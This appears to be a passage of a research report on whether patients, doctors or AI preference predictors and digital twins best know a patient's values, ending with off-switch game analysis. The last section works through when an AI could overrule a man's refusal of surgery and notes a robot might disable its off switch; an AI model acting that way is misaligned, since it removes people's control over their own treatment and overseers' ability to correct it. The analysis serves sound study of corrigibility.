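The form of the question may matter as much as the stakes. Ellis and Huang's subjects were given an empty box and had to decide for themselves what to mention, while the women rated items chosen for their relevance to the decision. If that explains the difference, the man will tell the surgeon more when she asks how he would feel about pads than when she asks what matters to him.

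### Preferences made up on the spot

Psychologists who speak of *constructed preferences* doubt the assumption, made so far in this report, that people have settled preferences and only need to report them. They think people often have no stored ranking and work one out when asked, so the answer depends partly on how the question is put. A plausible example is Bell and colleagues' experiment, in which the women were keener on treating a "cancer" than a "lesion".

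Some of Ellis and Huang's lotteries test for settled preferences more strictly. In one question, the subject chooses between a prize for certain and an 80% chance of a bigger prize. In another, she chooses between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the bigger one. The second question is just the first with every chance divided by four, yet people often take the sure thing in the first and the bigger prize in the second. Let *m* be how much the smaller prize is worth to her and *h* how much the bigger one is, and count winning nothing as zero. By taking the sure thing she implies that

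*m* > 0.8*h*

By taking the 20% chance she implies that 0.25*m* < 0.2*h*, and therefore that

*m* < 0.8*h*

No values of *m* and *h* satisfy both conditions. This is a version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. It matters for the man in our example because the calculation about his prostate needed a weight for each outcome. If he answers as this subject does, no set of weights will reproduce his choices, so he has none to give an adviser who asks for them.

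Three quarters of the subjects reversed themselves at least once in four tests of this general kind, some in the direction just described and some in the opposite one. Many of them may still have settled weights, since a subject with perfectly settled weights who slips on one choice in five would reverse herself at least once 73% of the time. But someone who picks the wrong lottery that often doesn't know very reliably what she would choose.

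People who reversed themselves more often were worse at explaining their preferences. For each additional reversal, predictions of a subject's choices were 4.1 points worse when based on the subject's written instructions and 2.6 points worse when the model worked from past choices. Among subjects with no reversals, the two methods did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to describe, although a person can still act on them.

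There is also evidence that patients' goals are stable. When some of the women in *Measuring decision quality* rated their goals a second time, their answers agreed fairly well with the first set (reliability scores of 0.64 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect). A companion paper on chemotherapy, also called *Measuring decision quality*, reports somewhat lower scores of 0.57 to 0.78. So patients don't make up new goals each time they are asked, at least after treatment. It is less clear whether their goals would be as stable in the week after a diagnosis.

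If our man really has no settled view about pads, premise 3 fails in an odd way. He doesn't know how much they matter to him, but the surgeon can't know it either, because there is nothing yet to know. (Some philosophers think that he would settle it by choosing.)

### Foreseeing how it will feel

A man who dreads incontinence pads but has never worn them is predicting how he would feel. Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*, and those about health often seem too gloomy.

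Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filtered their blood. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random moments during the day, and at each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Rating their mood in the moment avoids relying on memory and makes it harder for patients to make their week as a whole sound better than it was. Afterwards, both groups estimated how they would feel in other circumstances.

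| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy people expected dialysis to make them unhappy on average. The patients were in fact almost as cheerful as the healthy people, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The patients had adapted to their illness more than they realized, and they mistakenly thought that they would have been much happier with working kidneys, even happier than the healthy people were.

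Riis and colleagues compared dialysis patients with healthy people, rather than following the same people from health into illness. Patients might also call a moment "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant", though Riis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but most of those who refused answered a short questionnaire, and their mood was much the same as that of the participants. The finding that healthy people expect life on dialysis to be far worse than patients report looks solid. It doesn't automatically apply to living with incontinence pads, and Riis and colleagues accept that people never adapt to some conditions.

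A more basic difficulty is that a person's mood may not reflect what they care about. Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with how they feel when a computer prompts them to report their mood. A dialysis patient could be in good spirits most of the day and still be willing to give up a great deal to be free of the machine, without making any mistake. Economists use *decision utility* for how much a person values something, as shown by their choices, and *experience utility* for how good it feels to live through. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, consider what part each should play in public policy. The two can conflict for our man, who might pay a lot to avoid pads that he would hardly notice.

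The dialysis study is stronger evidence that people predict their feelings poorly than that they don't know what matters to them. How a man will feel after a year of wearing incontinence pads is a question of fact, even though the feelings are his, and the best evidence comes from other men who have worn them. A surgeon who has followed hundreds of such men may well predict his mood better than he can, and she should tell him what she has seen, as she would with any other medical fact. But she can't learn from their experience whether a loss he would get used to still counts as a loss, because that depends on what he values besides his mood.

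### More facts and more thought

Researchers have come closest to studying what people would endorse on reflection by informing patients, or getting them to think harder, and seeing whether they choose differently. They often do. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health charity, collects many examples. In a Toronto trial, 75% of patients with stable chest pain preferred surgery or a procedure to open their arteries, but only 58% did after going through material that explained the options. With full information, the share of back patients who chose surgery fell from 47% to 32% among those with a slipped disc, which tends to get better by itself, and rose from 29% to 39% among those with a narrowed spinal canal, which doesn't. *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care* (Sepucha and Belkora, 2010) describes a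 trial of women with early breast cancer in which 87% of those who received the usual care chose chemotherapy, compared with 57% of those who first saw their own chances with and without it.

Changes this large show that many patients would not stand by their first choice, but not that they misunderstood their own values. Mulley and colleagues report that 88% of patients like those in Toronto thought the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, which it doesn't, so those who changed their minds may only have corrected a false belief. The back patients are an even clearer case because each group moved toward the option the evidence favored.

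A few studies look more directly at values. When researchers prompted people facing the prospect of severe dementia to think carefully about what they valued, 22% came to prefer less intensive treatment. After patients with advanced cancer watched a short video that asked them to think about what they wanted from life support, 10% more of them preferred to avoid resuscitation and 13% more preferred to avoid a ventilator. Even here, it is hard to know what changed people's preferences, since a video about life support probably also teaches them what it involves.

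Doctors can routinely offer a *decision aid*, a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, covered 209 trials with 107,698 participants in its latest review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). In the 21 trials that measured whether choices matched people's informed values, people who used an aid were 75% more likely to make a matching choice than those with usual care. The reviewers have moderate confidence in that figure, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 113%. People who used aids also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge and felt surer of what mattered to them.

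Many patients evidently choose against their own values when they decide without help. No one disputes that patients can be ignorant of the facts, and this may again explain much of the problem. *Clarifying Values*, a review of 33 articles on exercises designed to make people weigh what they care about, reports that the exercises reduced choices at odds with the person's values by 4 percentage points. That is a modest gain for exercises meant for this purpose, though it can't be compared directly with the 75%, which is a relative increase in a different measure.

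The Cochrane results are puzzling because decision aids lead many more people to choices that match their stated values but don't reduce regret. Perhaps patients get used to whatever they chose, much as people get used to dialysis. Or a match with stated values may be a weaker sign of a good choice than it seems. Researchers measure the match by comparing a patient's choice with the patient's own account of their priorities, so a choice can match perfectly and still be wrong for the patient if that account is mistaken.

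### How well doctors do

None of this refutes premise 3 by itself, since people only have to know their own values better than their advisers do, which may not be difficult. Mulley and colleagues report that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients counted keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, when 59% did.

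Mulley and colleagues call this kind of error a "preference misdiagnosis" and explain why doctors rarely discover one. They imagine two women who each have surgery for breast cancer. When the hospital finds that the first never had cancer, it opens an inquiry. The second did have cancer, but she was 78 with a failing heart and would have chosen hormone treatment if she had known about it. She regrets the operation but tells nobody, so her surgeon still thinks he judged her correctly.

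The striking breast cancer figures come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), whose surveys averaged only 17 patients and 21 health professionals each. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), an earlier account of what appears to be the same research, reports 15 patients and 14 professionals for surgery, and 17 patients and 27 professionals for drug treatment. The percentages are consistent with 1 patient in 15 against 10 professionals in 14 for surgery, and 10 patients in 17 against 26 professionals in 27 for drug treatment.

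Gaps that wide would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small, but the exact percentages mean very little. Participants also had to pick the three items that mattered most. If the 7% comes from those picks, as seems likely, a woman who left her breast out of her top three might still have cared about it a good deal. The patients were survivors looking back on their decision. The professionals were judging what matters to patients in general, which is easier to get wrong than the priorities of a woman who is in the room and can be asked. Lee and colleagues found clear differences between patients and professionals on 10 of the 27 values they tested, so the two famous examples are among the worst. The professionals overestimated how much women wanted to keep the breast, but they underestimated how much women considering reconstruction wanted to avoid a prosthesis. Of those women, 77%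 thought avoiding one was very important, and only 28% of professionals expected that.

Mulley and colleagues also cite a Canadian study in which expert doctors identified patients suitable for a joint replacement. After a conversation about the options and their likely results, only 8 to 15% of those patients wanted one. The researchers had asked the doctors to consider only medical information, so the doctors hadn't misjudged anyone's wishes. But if the doctors had also made the decisions, most of these patients would have had major surgery they did not want.

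The simplest remedy is for the doctor to ask the patient about his priorities. But most of what she then knows about them is what he told her, including anything he got wrong, so she needs another source to improve on his account. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter version of the King's Fund report in the *BMJ*, suggests several. Doctors could watch how patients react to each option. They could also start from data on what other patients with the same illness wanted, or on what especially well-informed patients chose. Yet the article also advises doctors to tell patients that "only the patient can be the expert on the patient's fears and desires", which fits badly with these suggestions. If a doctor can work out from reactions and data what a patient would choose with full information, the patient is no longer the only expert, and may not be the best one.

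For now, the patient is the better judge of his own values on most counts. A surgeon who has met him twice can hardly know better than he does what he would choose today, and most of what she knows of his priorities she has learned from him. She may be the better judge of how he will feel in three years about using pads. None of these studies tested whether doctors or patients better predict what the patient would endorse on reflection, but he has a lifetime of evidence about himself and she has perhaps an hour. So premise 3 is probably true of him and his surgeon, largely because she has so little evidence. An adviser with more might do better. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an AI that had seen two of a person's choices predicted the rest about as well as one that had read the person's own instructions.

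## How well AI predicts what one person wants

An AI system can have far more evidence about a patient than a surgeon who has met him twice. Its designers might give it years of his messages, his answers to hundreds of survey questions, or a record of what he chose in similar cases. Researchers have tested such systems on medical choices and ordinary surveys, and some of the scores look high. But people agree about many things, so a system can score well while learning little about the individual.

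### How the systems work

Much of the medical research concerns patients who have lost the capacity to make their own decisions, so a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, has to decide for them. Doctors ask surrogates to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. A *preference predictor* is a statistical or AI system that estimates which treatment a given patient would choose, and its proponents hope it will reduce how much surrogates have to guess.

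Annette Rid and David Wendler, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed predicting a patient's treatment preferences from those of other people. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would accept in various hypothetical situations and record demographic details such as age and sex. The system would predict that a new patient wants what demographically similar people tend to want. Two patients with the same demographic profile would always get the same prediction, however different their values.

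Earp and his co-authors would rather use the patient's own data. They propose a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model *fine-tuned* on one patient. Engineers would continue training a general model on texts that the patient wrote or that describe him, until its answers resembled his.

A *digital twin* is a language model that has extensive data about one person and answers questions as that person would. Builders usually put the data in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Others have used transcripts of long interviews. No set of inputs captures a whole person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" that only has to be close enough to be useful.

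A designer can also have the person choose between made-up options and infer his values from his choices. Let *s* be how bad the man thinks it would be for his cancer to spread, and *d* how bad it would be to need pads every day. Suppose he would accept an operation that spares 5 men in 100 from spread but leaves 14 more needing pads. Then 5*s* > 14*d*, so he thinks spread is more than 2.8 times as bad as pads. If he would refuse the operation when it leaves 20 more men needing pads instead of 14, then 5*s* < 20*d*, and his two answers put the ratio of *s* to *d* between 2.8 and 4.

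Real people are less consistent than this. Statisticians therefore usually assume only that a person is more likely to choose an option the more he prefers it. A common formula for the chance that he picks option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(V_A − V_B))

where V_A and V_B are the values of the two options, built up from chances and weights as before, and *e* is about 2.72. If the options are equally good, the chance is 50%. If A is better by two units, it is 88%. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable, and can then predict his choice between options he has never seen. These are the *w*s that the ProtecT trial could not supply.

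### Predicting treatment choices

Nobody can properly check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. He may have left no record of his wishes, he can't answer, and he may die without recovering. Earp and colleagues point out that even if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Researchers therefore ask competent people what they would choose in a hypothetical situation, and count how often the surrogate or the machine predicts that choice. Healthy people's ideas about illness can be badly wrong, as the dialysis study showed, but nobody has found a better standard.

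Surrogates are poor at predicting what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than those who were simply next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't help. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* gives a range of 54 to 68% for choices between accepting and refusing a treatment, where random guessing would be right half the time.

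A machine therefore has to beat the relatives' average of 68%, which is a low bar. A machine-learning predictor by Starke, Jox and their colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, was up to 70.6% accurate. Earp and colleagues find this ironic, because Starke and Jox had earlier criticized the P4 proposal as too optimistic. But the 68% average comes from other studies, with different patients and questions, so a lead of two or three points shows only that the system is about as good as a relative.

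NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a more personal system under development at the National University of Singapore. It presents a person with scenarios, learns how priorities such as comfort and independence shift between them, and then suggests treatments in new cases. In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. That figure is better evidence of accurate prediction if participants gave their own answers before seeing the system's, because it is much easier to accept a sensible suggestion than to arrive at it independently.

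Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, by now an old model, on choices between treatments in two studies. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70% accuracy. After seeing only five, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after five, and its stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy.

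The researchers based these synthetic patients, 50 in the cancer study and 605 in the kidney study, on real patients' answers. In the kidney study, they drew each patient's weights from a statistical model, so each patient had definite weights for GPT-4 to find. Real patients may not have definite weights if they are as inconsistent as Ellis and Huang's subjects were about lotteries. The results show that a language model can infer a patient's weights from a handful of choices if the patient has definite weights.

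Showing a language model a person's past answers does not always help it predict what they want. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) posed dilemmas about which patient should receive a scarce organ. Showing language models 20 of a person's answers hardly improved their predictions of the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 answers was right 82% of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the answers contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. For a narrow set of choices, a simple model trained on someone's answers may be a better guide to their values than a chatbot shown the same answers.

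### What an 88% score means

Most digital twins predict survey answers, which are easier to collect than treatment choices. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions about their personality, politics, reasoning and spending. They gave GPT-4.1-mini most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from well-known experiments on judgment and a survey about buying 40 products. A few weeks later, the same people answered the held-back questions again.

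The second round measures *test-retest consistency*, or how often people give the same answer when asked the same question later. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, researchers on a similar project repeated their questions after two weeks because preferences often change. Penalizing a twin for missing an answer that the person would not repeat would be harsh, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency and report the result.

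The twins that Toubia and colleagues built had a raw accuracy of 71.7%, which was 87.7% of the benchmark. It follows that

people's agreement with themselves = 71.7% ÷ 0.877 ≈ 82%

The 88% figure is the twins' score divided by the people's. The twins got about 72% of answers right, and the people matched their own answers only 82% of the time.

The 72 also includes credit for near misses. For a question with a numerical scale, Toubia and colleagues defined accuracy as

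1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a woman answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 4, the twin is off by two steps out of a possible six and scores 67%. Random guessing scores 59.2% on this measure, which is 72% of the benchmark, people's agreement with themselves. The twins' score was a little over halfway from random guessing to that benchmark.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that twins with both interviews and surveys reached 86% of people's own consistency. A revision in November 2026 gives raw figures for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes:

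| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

By these figures, the best twins in the table reached about 92% of the benchmark. Basic facts such as age and sex were enough to reach 76%, so two hours of conversation and a long survey added about 16 percentage points. This gain shows that the twins use at least some information about the individual.

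### The average person and this person

Comparing a twin's predictions with predictions that ignore the person shows what the twin adds. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes this comparison on four published datasets. For each question, it uses the other participants' average answer as each person's predicted answer.

| Questions | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the average answer | Share of the differences between people that the AI explained |
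|---|---|---|---|
| The held-back questions in *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Newer studies of people from the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Political attitudes, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the twins in every comparison. On the *Twin-2K-500* questions, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the twins reached 89.0% (slightly more than Toubia and colleagues reported, because Ahn and colleagues had to reconstruct the scoring). Knowing how other people had answered a question therefore did more for accuracy than having 500 answers about the person. The comparison is a little unfair because the twins weren't given the average, and a researcher with a new question wouldn't have it either. But a hospital could find the average by asking other patients, as Rid and Wendler suggested.

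The last column matters most for our man. Suppose men rate how much they would mind wearing pads from 0 to 100, and the average is 70, but he says 40. An adviser needs to know about that 30-point gap to advise him in particular. Some of it may be accidental, because he was in a good mood or had just met a cheerful man who wears pads. If he says 50 a month later, only 20 points of the gap have lasted.

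Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers in *Twin-2K-500* to separate lasting differences from chance ones, and found that 61.2% of the variation in people's distance from the average was stable. Only 6.4 of those 61.2 percentage points came from a general habit of answering high or low. The other 54.8 were specific to the combination of person and question, like our man's unusual calm about pads. The twins recovered about a tenth of that specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

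Knowing someone well in general may not reveal much about how they would answer a particular question. A man's politics, anxiety level and attitude to saving money give little hint of how he would feel about pads. The twins did far better on ten questions about support for government policies, where the earlier surveys had covered party and ideology. The specific information they recovered amounted to 13.4 percentage points of the variation on those questions, against 0.4 on 29 others. A twin based on questions about the man's body and daily routine might do better than one based on questions about his personality.

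Part of the problem is the models, though. A standard regression that used other participants' data to learn how earlier answers relate to the new question explained 15.4% of the differences between people, nearly three times as much as the language model did with the same records. Park and colleagues also improved a model by training it on other people's self-reports and answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy to 75.2%. But fine-tuning can also make models worse at telling individuals apart, as it did in two cases that Ahn and colleagues examined, even though the spread of answers became more realistic in one of them.

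A twin can reproduce the overall result of an experiment without usefully predicting how each person will behave. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 experiments from the *Twin-2K-500* data. In one, people favored a riskier option when its description stressed losses instead of gains. The twins showed the same effect, slightly exaggerated. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and only two had a correlation above 0.10.

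Wang and colleagues wondered whether the questions were too remote from the information the twins had, so they tried an easier case. People rated the two American political parties, and the model's input included which party each person supported. The average correlation was 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for the later GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.02 to 0.11 between versions of Llama and fell slightly between versions of Qwen.

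Newer models have also helped little on the original questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several of these models on those questions and got accuracies of 67.8 to 72.0%, no real improvement on GPT-4.1-mini. For about half of the tasks, the correlations between people and their twins were no higher than random answers could produce. So far, greater general ability has not made models much better at predicting individuals' answers, though that could change given how fast they are improving.

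A P4 would learn from a person's writings, and the evidence on that is weaker still. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts helped in some cases and not in others. Gemma, one of the small models, did slightly better on openness to experience without the posts. GPT-4's average error on that trait was a respectable 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but its error was 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open. The posts averaged under 900 words per person, so this is a poor test of what a current model could do with ten years of email.

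So far, AI models that predict what an individual patient wants have often been least accurate for people with unusual priorities. This is worrying for clinical use, because these are the patients for whom an individual model would be most useful. A patient with ordinary priorities would do about as well with a prediction based on the average patient.

Twins also differ from people in a way that matters for medicine. Toubia and colleagues asked people about a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Psychologists call such refusals *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm that comes from doing nothing to a smaller harm that comes from acting. The models that Zhang and Ma tested on this question also refused far less often than people, from 0.2 to 9.4%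 of the time. Surgery could harm our man directly, while monitoring leaves him with a danger he already has. If that difference matters to him, his twin may well recommend an operation he would refuse. It's debatable whether his refusal would be a mistake or an expression of his values, but a twin that leaves out this preference without saying so fails to predict what he wants.

### Whether a model can be more accurate than the person

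In nearly all of this research, a prediction is correct if it matches what the person says. By that standard, no model can be more accurate than the person. If a patient says he would choose monitoring, a system that predicted he would choose surgery is wrong. A perfect score would mean only that consulting the system is as good as asking him. That would be very valuable if he were unconscious, but while he is able to answer, someone can ask him.

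These scores could not show that premise 3 is false, however high they were. An adviser that knew a person's values better than he does would sometimes disagree with him and be right, but the usual scoring counts every such disagreement as an error.

There is an apparent exception when researchers compare answers given at different times. Suppose that our man leans toward monitoring, but that on any given day there is a 10% chance that he says "surgery" because something has rattled him. If a researcher asks him twice, his answers agree when he gives his usual answer both times or his unusual one both times:

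0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a man choosing between two options answers "monitoring" 90% of the time, with each answer independent of the last. Two of his answers will match 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts "monitoring" will be right 90% of the time. Its makers could truthfully report that it had reached 110% of his test-retest consistency. That consistency is a ceiling only for a predictor as changeable as the person, though writers often treat it as a ceiling for any predictor. Ahn and colleagues found the same thing in real data. People's earlier answers recovered only 58% of the stable, question-specific part of their later ones, because the earlier answers also varied by chance. In principle a model could recover all of it.

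A twin that passed 100% would only have been more accurate than a single answer given on a single day. The man in our example could get much the same benefit by thinking about the decision for a week and noticing which answer he usually favored. He too might be right 90% of the time if someone asked him to predict his usual answer instead of asking how he felt that morning.

To show that a model understands someone better than he understands himself, researchers need a standard other than the answer he gives today. His later choices are the easiest standard to use. He and the model could both predict what he will choose, and researchers could see who was right. Several studies have come close to this test. In *Twin-2K-500*, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones much better than their digital twins did. On the General Social Survey, people's earlier answers matched their later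 ones 79.5% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the best model. However, the people had already answered the same questions, and the models had not. Ellis and Huang's lottery study comes closest to favoring the model, which did slightly better with people's past choices than with their written instructions. But it tested how well people describe their preferences, not how well they predict their choices.

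Later choices are an imperfect standard for judging predictions, because people sometimes choose badly. If the patient panics on the day and asks for surgery, a model that predicted this would be right about his behavior without showing that surgery fits his values. Behavior can also be hard to predict. When Park and colleagues gave people choices with real money at stake, interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions.

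Researchers could instead ask people later how satisfied they are. A model might well predict their answers better than they could themselves, since it could learn from thousands of others who have lived with the same condition. But satisfaction is no better than mood as a guide to values, because a man might end up equally content after surgery or monitoring.

Toubia, Park, Cheng and their colleagues did not set out to test whether a person's first choice or a model's prediction comes closer to the choice he would endorse on reflection, and their results can't be used to settle it. Researchers could test this by recording our man's first choice and a model's prediction of his considered one, giving him good information and several weeks to think, and then asking which choice he stands by. They would have to keep the model's answer from him until then, because a fluent explanation of why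 he really wants monitoring might persuade him to choose it.

All three standards still depend on the man himself. A model could beat him only by predicting his later choice, his later contentment or his considered opinion better than he can today. In that sense a model could be more accurate about his values than he is, and the evidence about snap decisions and uninformed patients suggests that there is room for this. But it would be more accurate only at one moment, in the middle of a frightening week, and the proof would have to come from the same man when he was better placed to judge.

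## When better prediction outweighs the person's own say

Suppose an AI system does estimate our man's values better than he can in the week after his diagnosis. Premise 5 gives the decision to whoever can best combine the facts with those values. The simplest reading of the premise is as a claim about results: the man should get the treatment that is best by his own values, and whoever is most likely to pick that treatment should decide. On this reading, his say matters only as far as it improves the choice, and one can calculate by how much.

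### What his answer is worth

Let *U* be how much better surgery would be for him than monitoring, all things considered, so that *U* is negative if monitoring is better. The AI doesn't know *U*, but it has some idea of how likely the various possibilities are. It could act on its average estimate, written E[*U*], and arrange surgery if that is above zero. Or it could ask him. If he knows *U*, he will agree to surgery exactly when surgery is better. The difference between the two policies is

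value of asking = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the AI estimates an 80% chance that surgery would leave a patient 10 units better off and a 20% chance that it would leave him 20 units worse off. Arranging surgery without asking him yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units on average. If the AI asks, he agrees in the good case and refuses in the bad one, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average, so asking adds 4 units. If the AI is instead 99% sure that surgery is better, arranging it without asking yields 9.7 units and asking yields 9.9, so asking adds only 0.2.

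In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. They proved that the value of asking is never negative, because a human who knows *U*, the action's value to them, does at least as well as any choice made without that knowledge. The value of asking falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of *U*. A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

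The proof assumes that the human makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the man sometimes answers wrongly and the AI always does as he says. When the AI is 80% sure of surgery, obeying him is the better policy unless he is wrong more than a third of the time. When it is 99% sure, the limit drops to 2%. A man who gives his unusual answer one day in ten, because something has rattled him, is worth obeying in the first case but not in the second. If the AI is completely certain, any chance of error makes obeying him the worse policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. In our example, asking the man is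 better than arranging surgery outright when the expected harm his refusals would prevent is greater than the expected benefit they would lose.

The AI could also ask him and then make up its own mind. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, distinguishes this from deference, with which it is easily confused. Listening doesn't make the expected outcome worse, since the AI can always disregard the answer, assuming the question itself doesn't change what he wants. Obeying can make it much worse. In Neth's example, an AI assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel, and an error rate just over 1.2% in her answers is enough to make booking without asking better than doing what she says.

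The same thing happens to our man when the AI is 99% sure and he is wrong one time in ten. If he refuses surgery, the AI should lower its confidence from 99% to about 92%, but surgery is still much the better option, so the AI would listen to him and then go ahead as planned. Many people will feel that he has a right to refuse whatever the odds, but a calculation about outcomes doesn't include that right.

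### Two imperfect judges

Nobody knows *U* exactly, so a fairer comparison gives both the man and the AI some error. Suppose that among men in his position the true difference between the treatments follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Surgery is then better for half of them and monitoring for the other half. The man's estimate equals the true difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so his errors are typically as large as the differences he is trying to judge. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are independent of his.

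Anyone who picks whichever treatment looks better to them can expect to gain

0.399 / √(1 + σ²)

compared with choosing blindly, where σ is the standard deviation of their errors. The 0.399 is what a perfect judge would gain. The square root appears because errors spread out the apparent differences without making the real ones any larger, so a sensible judge who sees a difference of *r* should expect a true difference of only *r*/(1 + σ²).

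| Who decides | Expected gain | How often they pick the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The man | 0.282 | 75% |
| The AI | 0.357 | 85% |
| The AI, also weighing the man's report | 0.364 | 87% |
| A perfect judge | 0.399 | 100% |

To combine the two views, the AI should weight each by the inverse of its error variance. This gives the man's view a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of 4, so his counts for a fifth of the total. Out of 100 such men, about 28 would disagree with the AI. With these weights, the AI would adopt the man's view in about 6 of those cases and overrule him in the other 22. Of the men it overrules, about 17 would be better off as a result and 5 worse off.

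So the man's say still counts as evidence, but it should no longer settle the decision. Moving the decision from him to the AI raises the expected gain by 26%, and adding his report as evidence raises it by only another 2%.

That 2% depends on his errors being independent of the AI's, which is doubtful if the AI learned his values from his own messages and answers, because it will have picked up some of his mistakes. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, his report adds nothing. The off-switch game excludes this possibility by making the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a later version in which each side may know things the other doesn't. One result is that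 a rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one.

An obvious compromise is for the AI to tell the man its estimate and let him decide. In principle, if he gives the AI's estimate four times the weight of his own impression, he will gain 0.364, the same as if the AI did the weighting.

People don't seem to be good at judging when to defer to a better predictor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' analysis of 106 earlier experiments, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), suggests why. When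 the human was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

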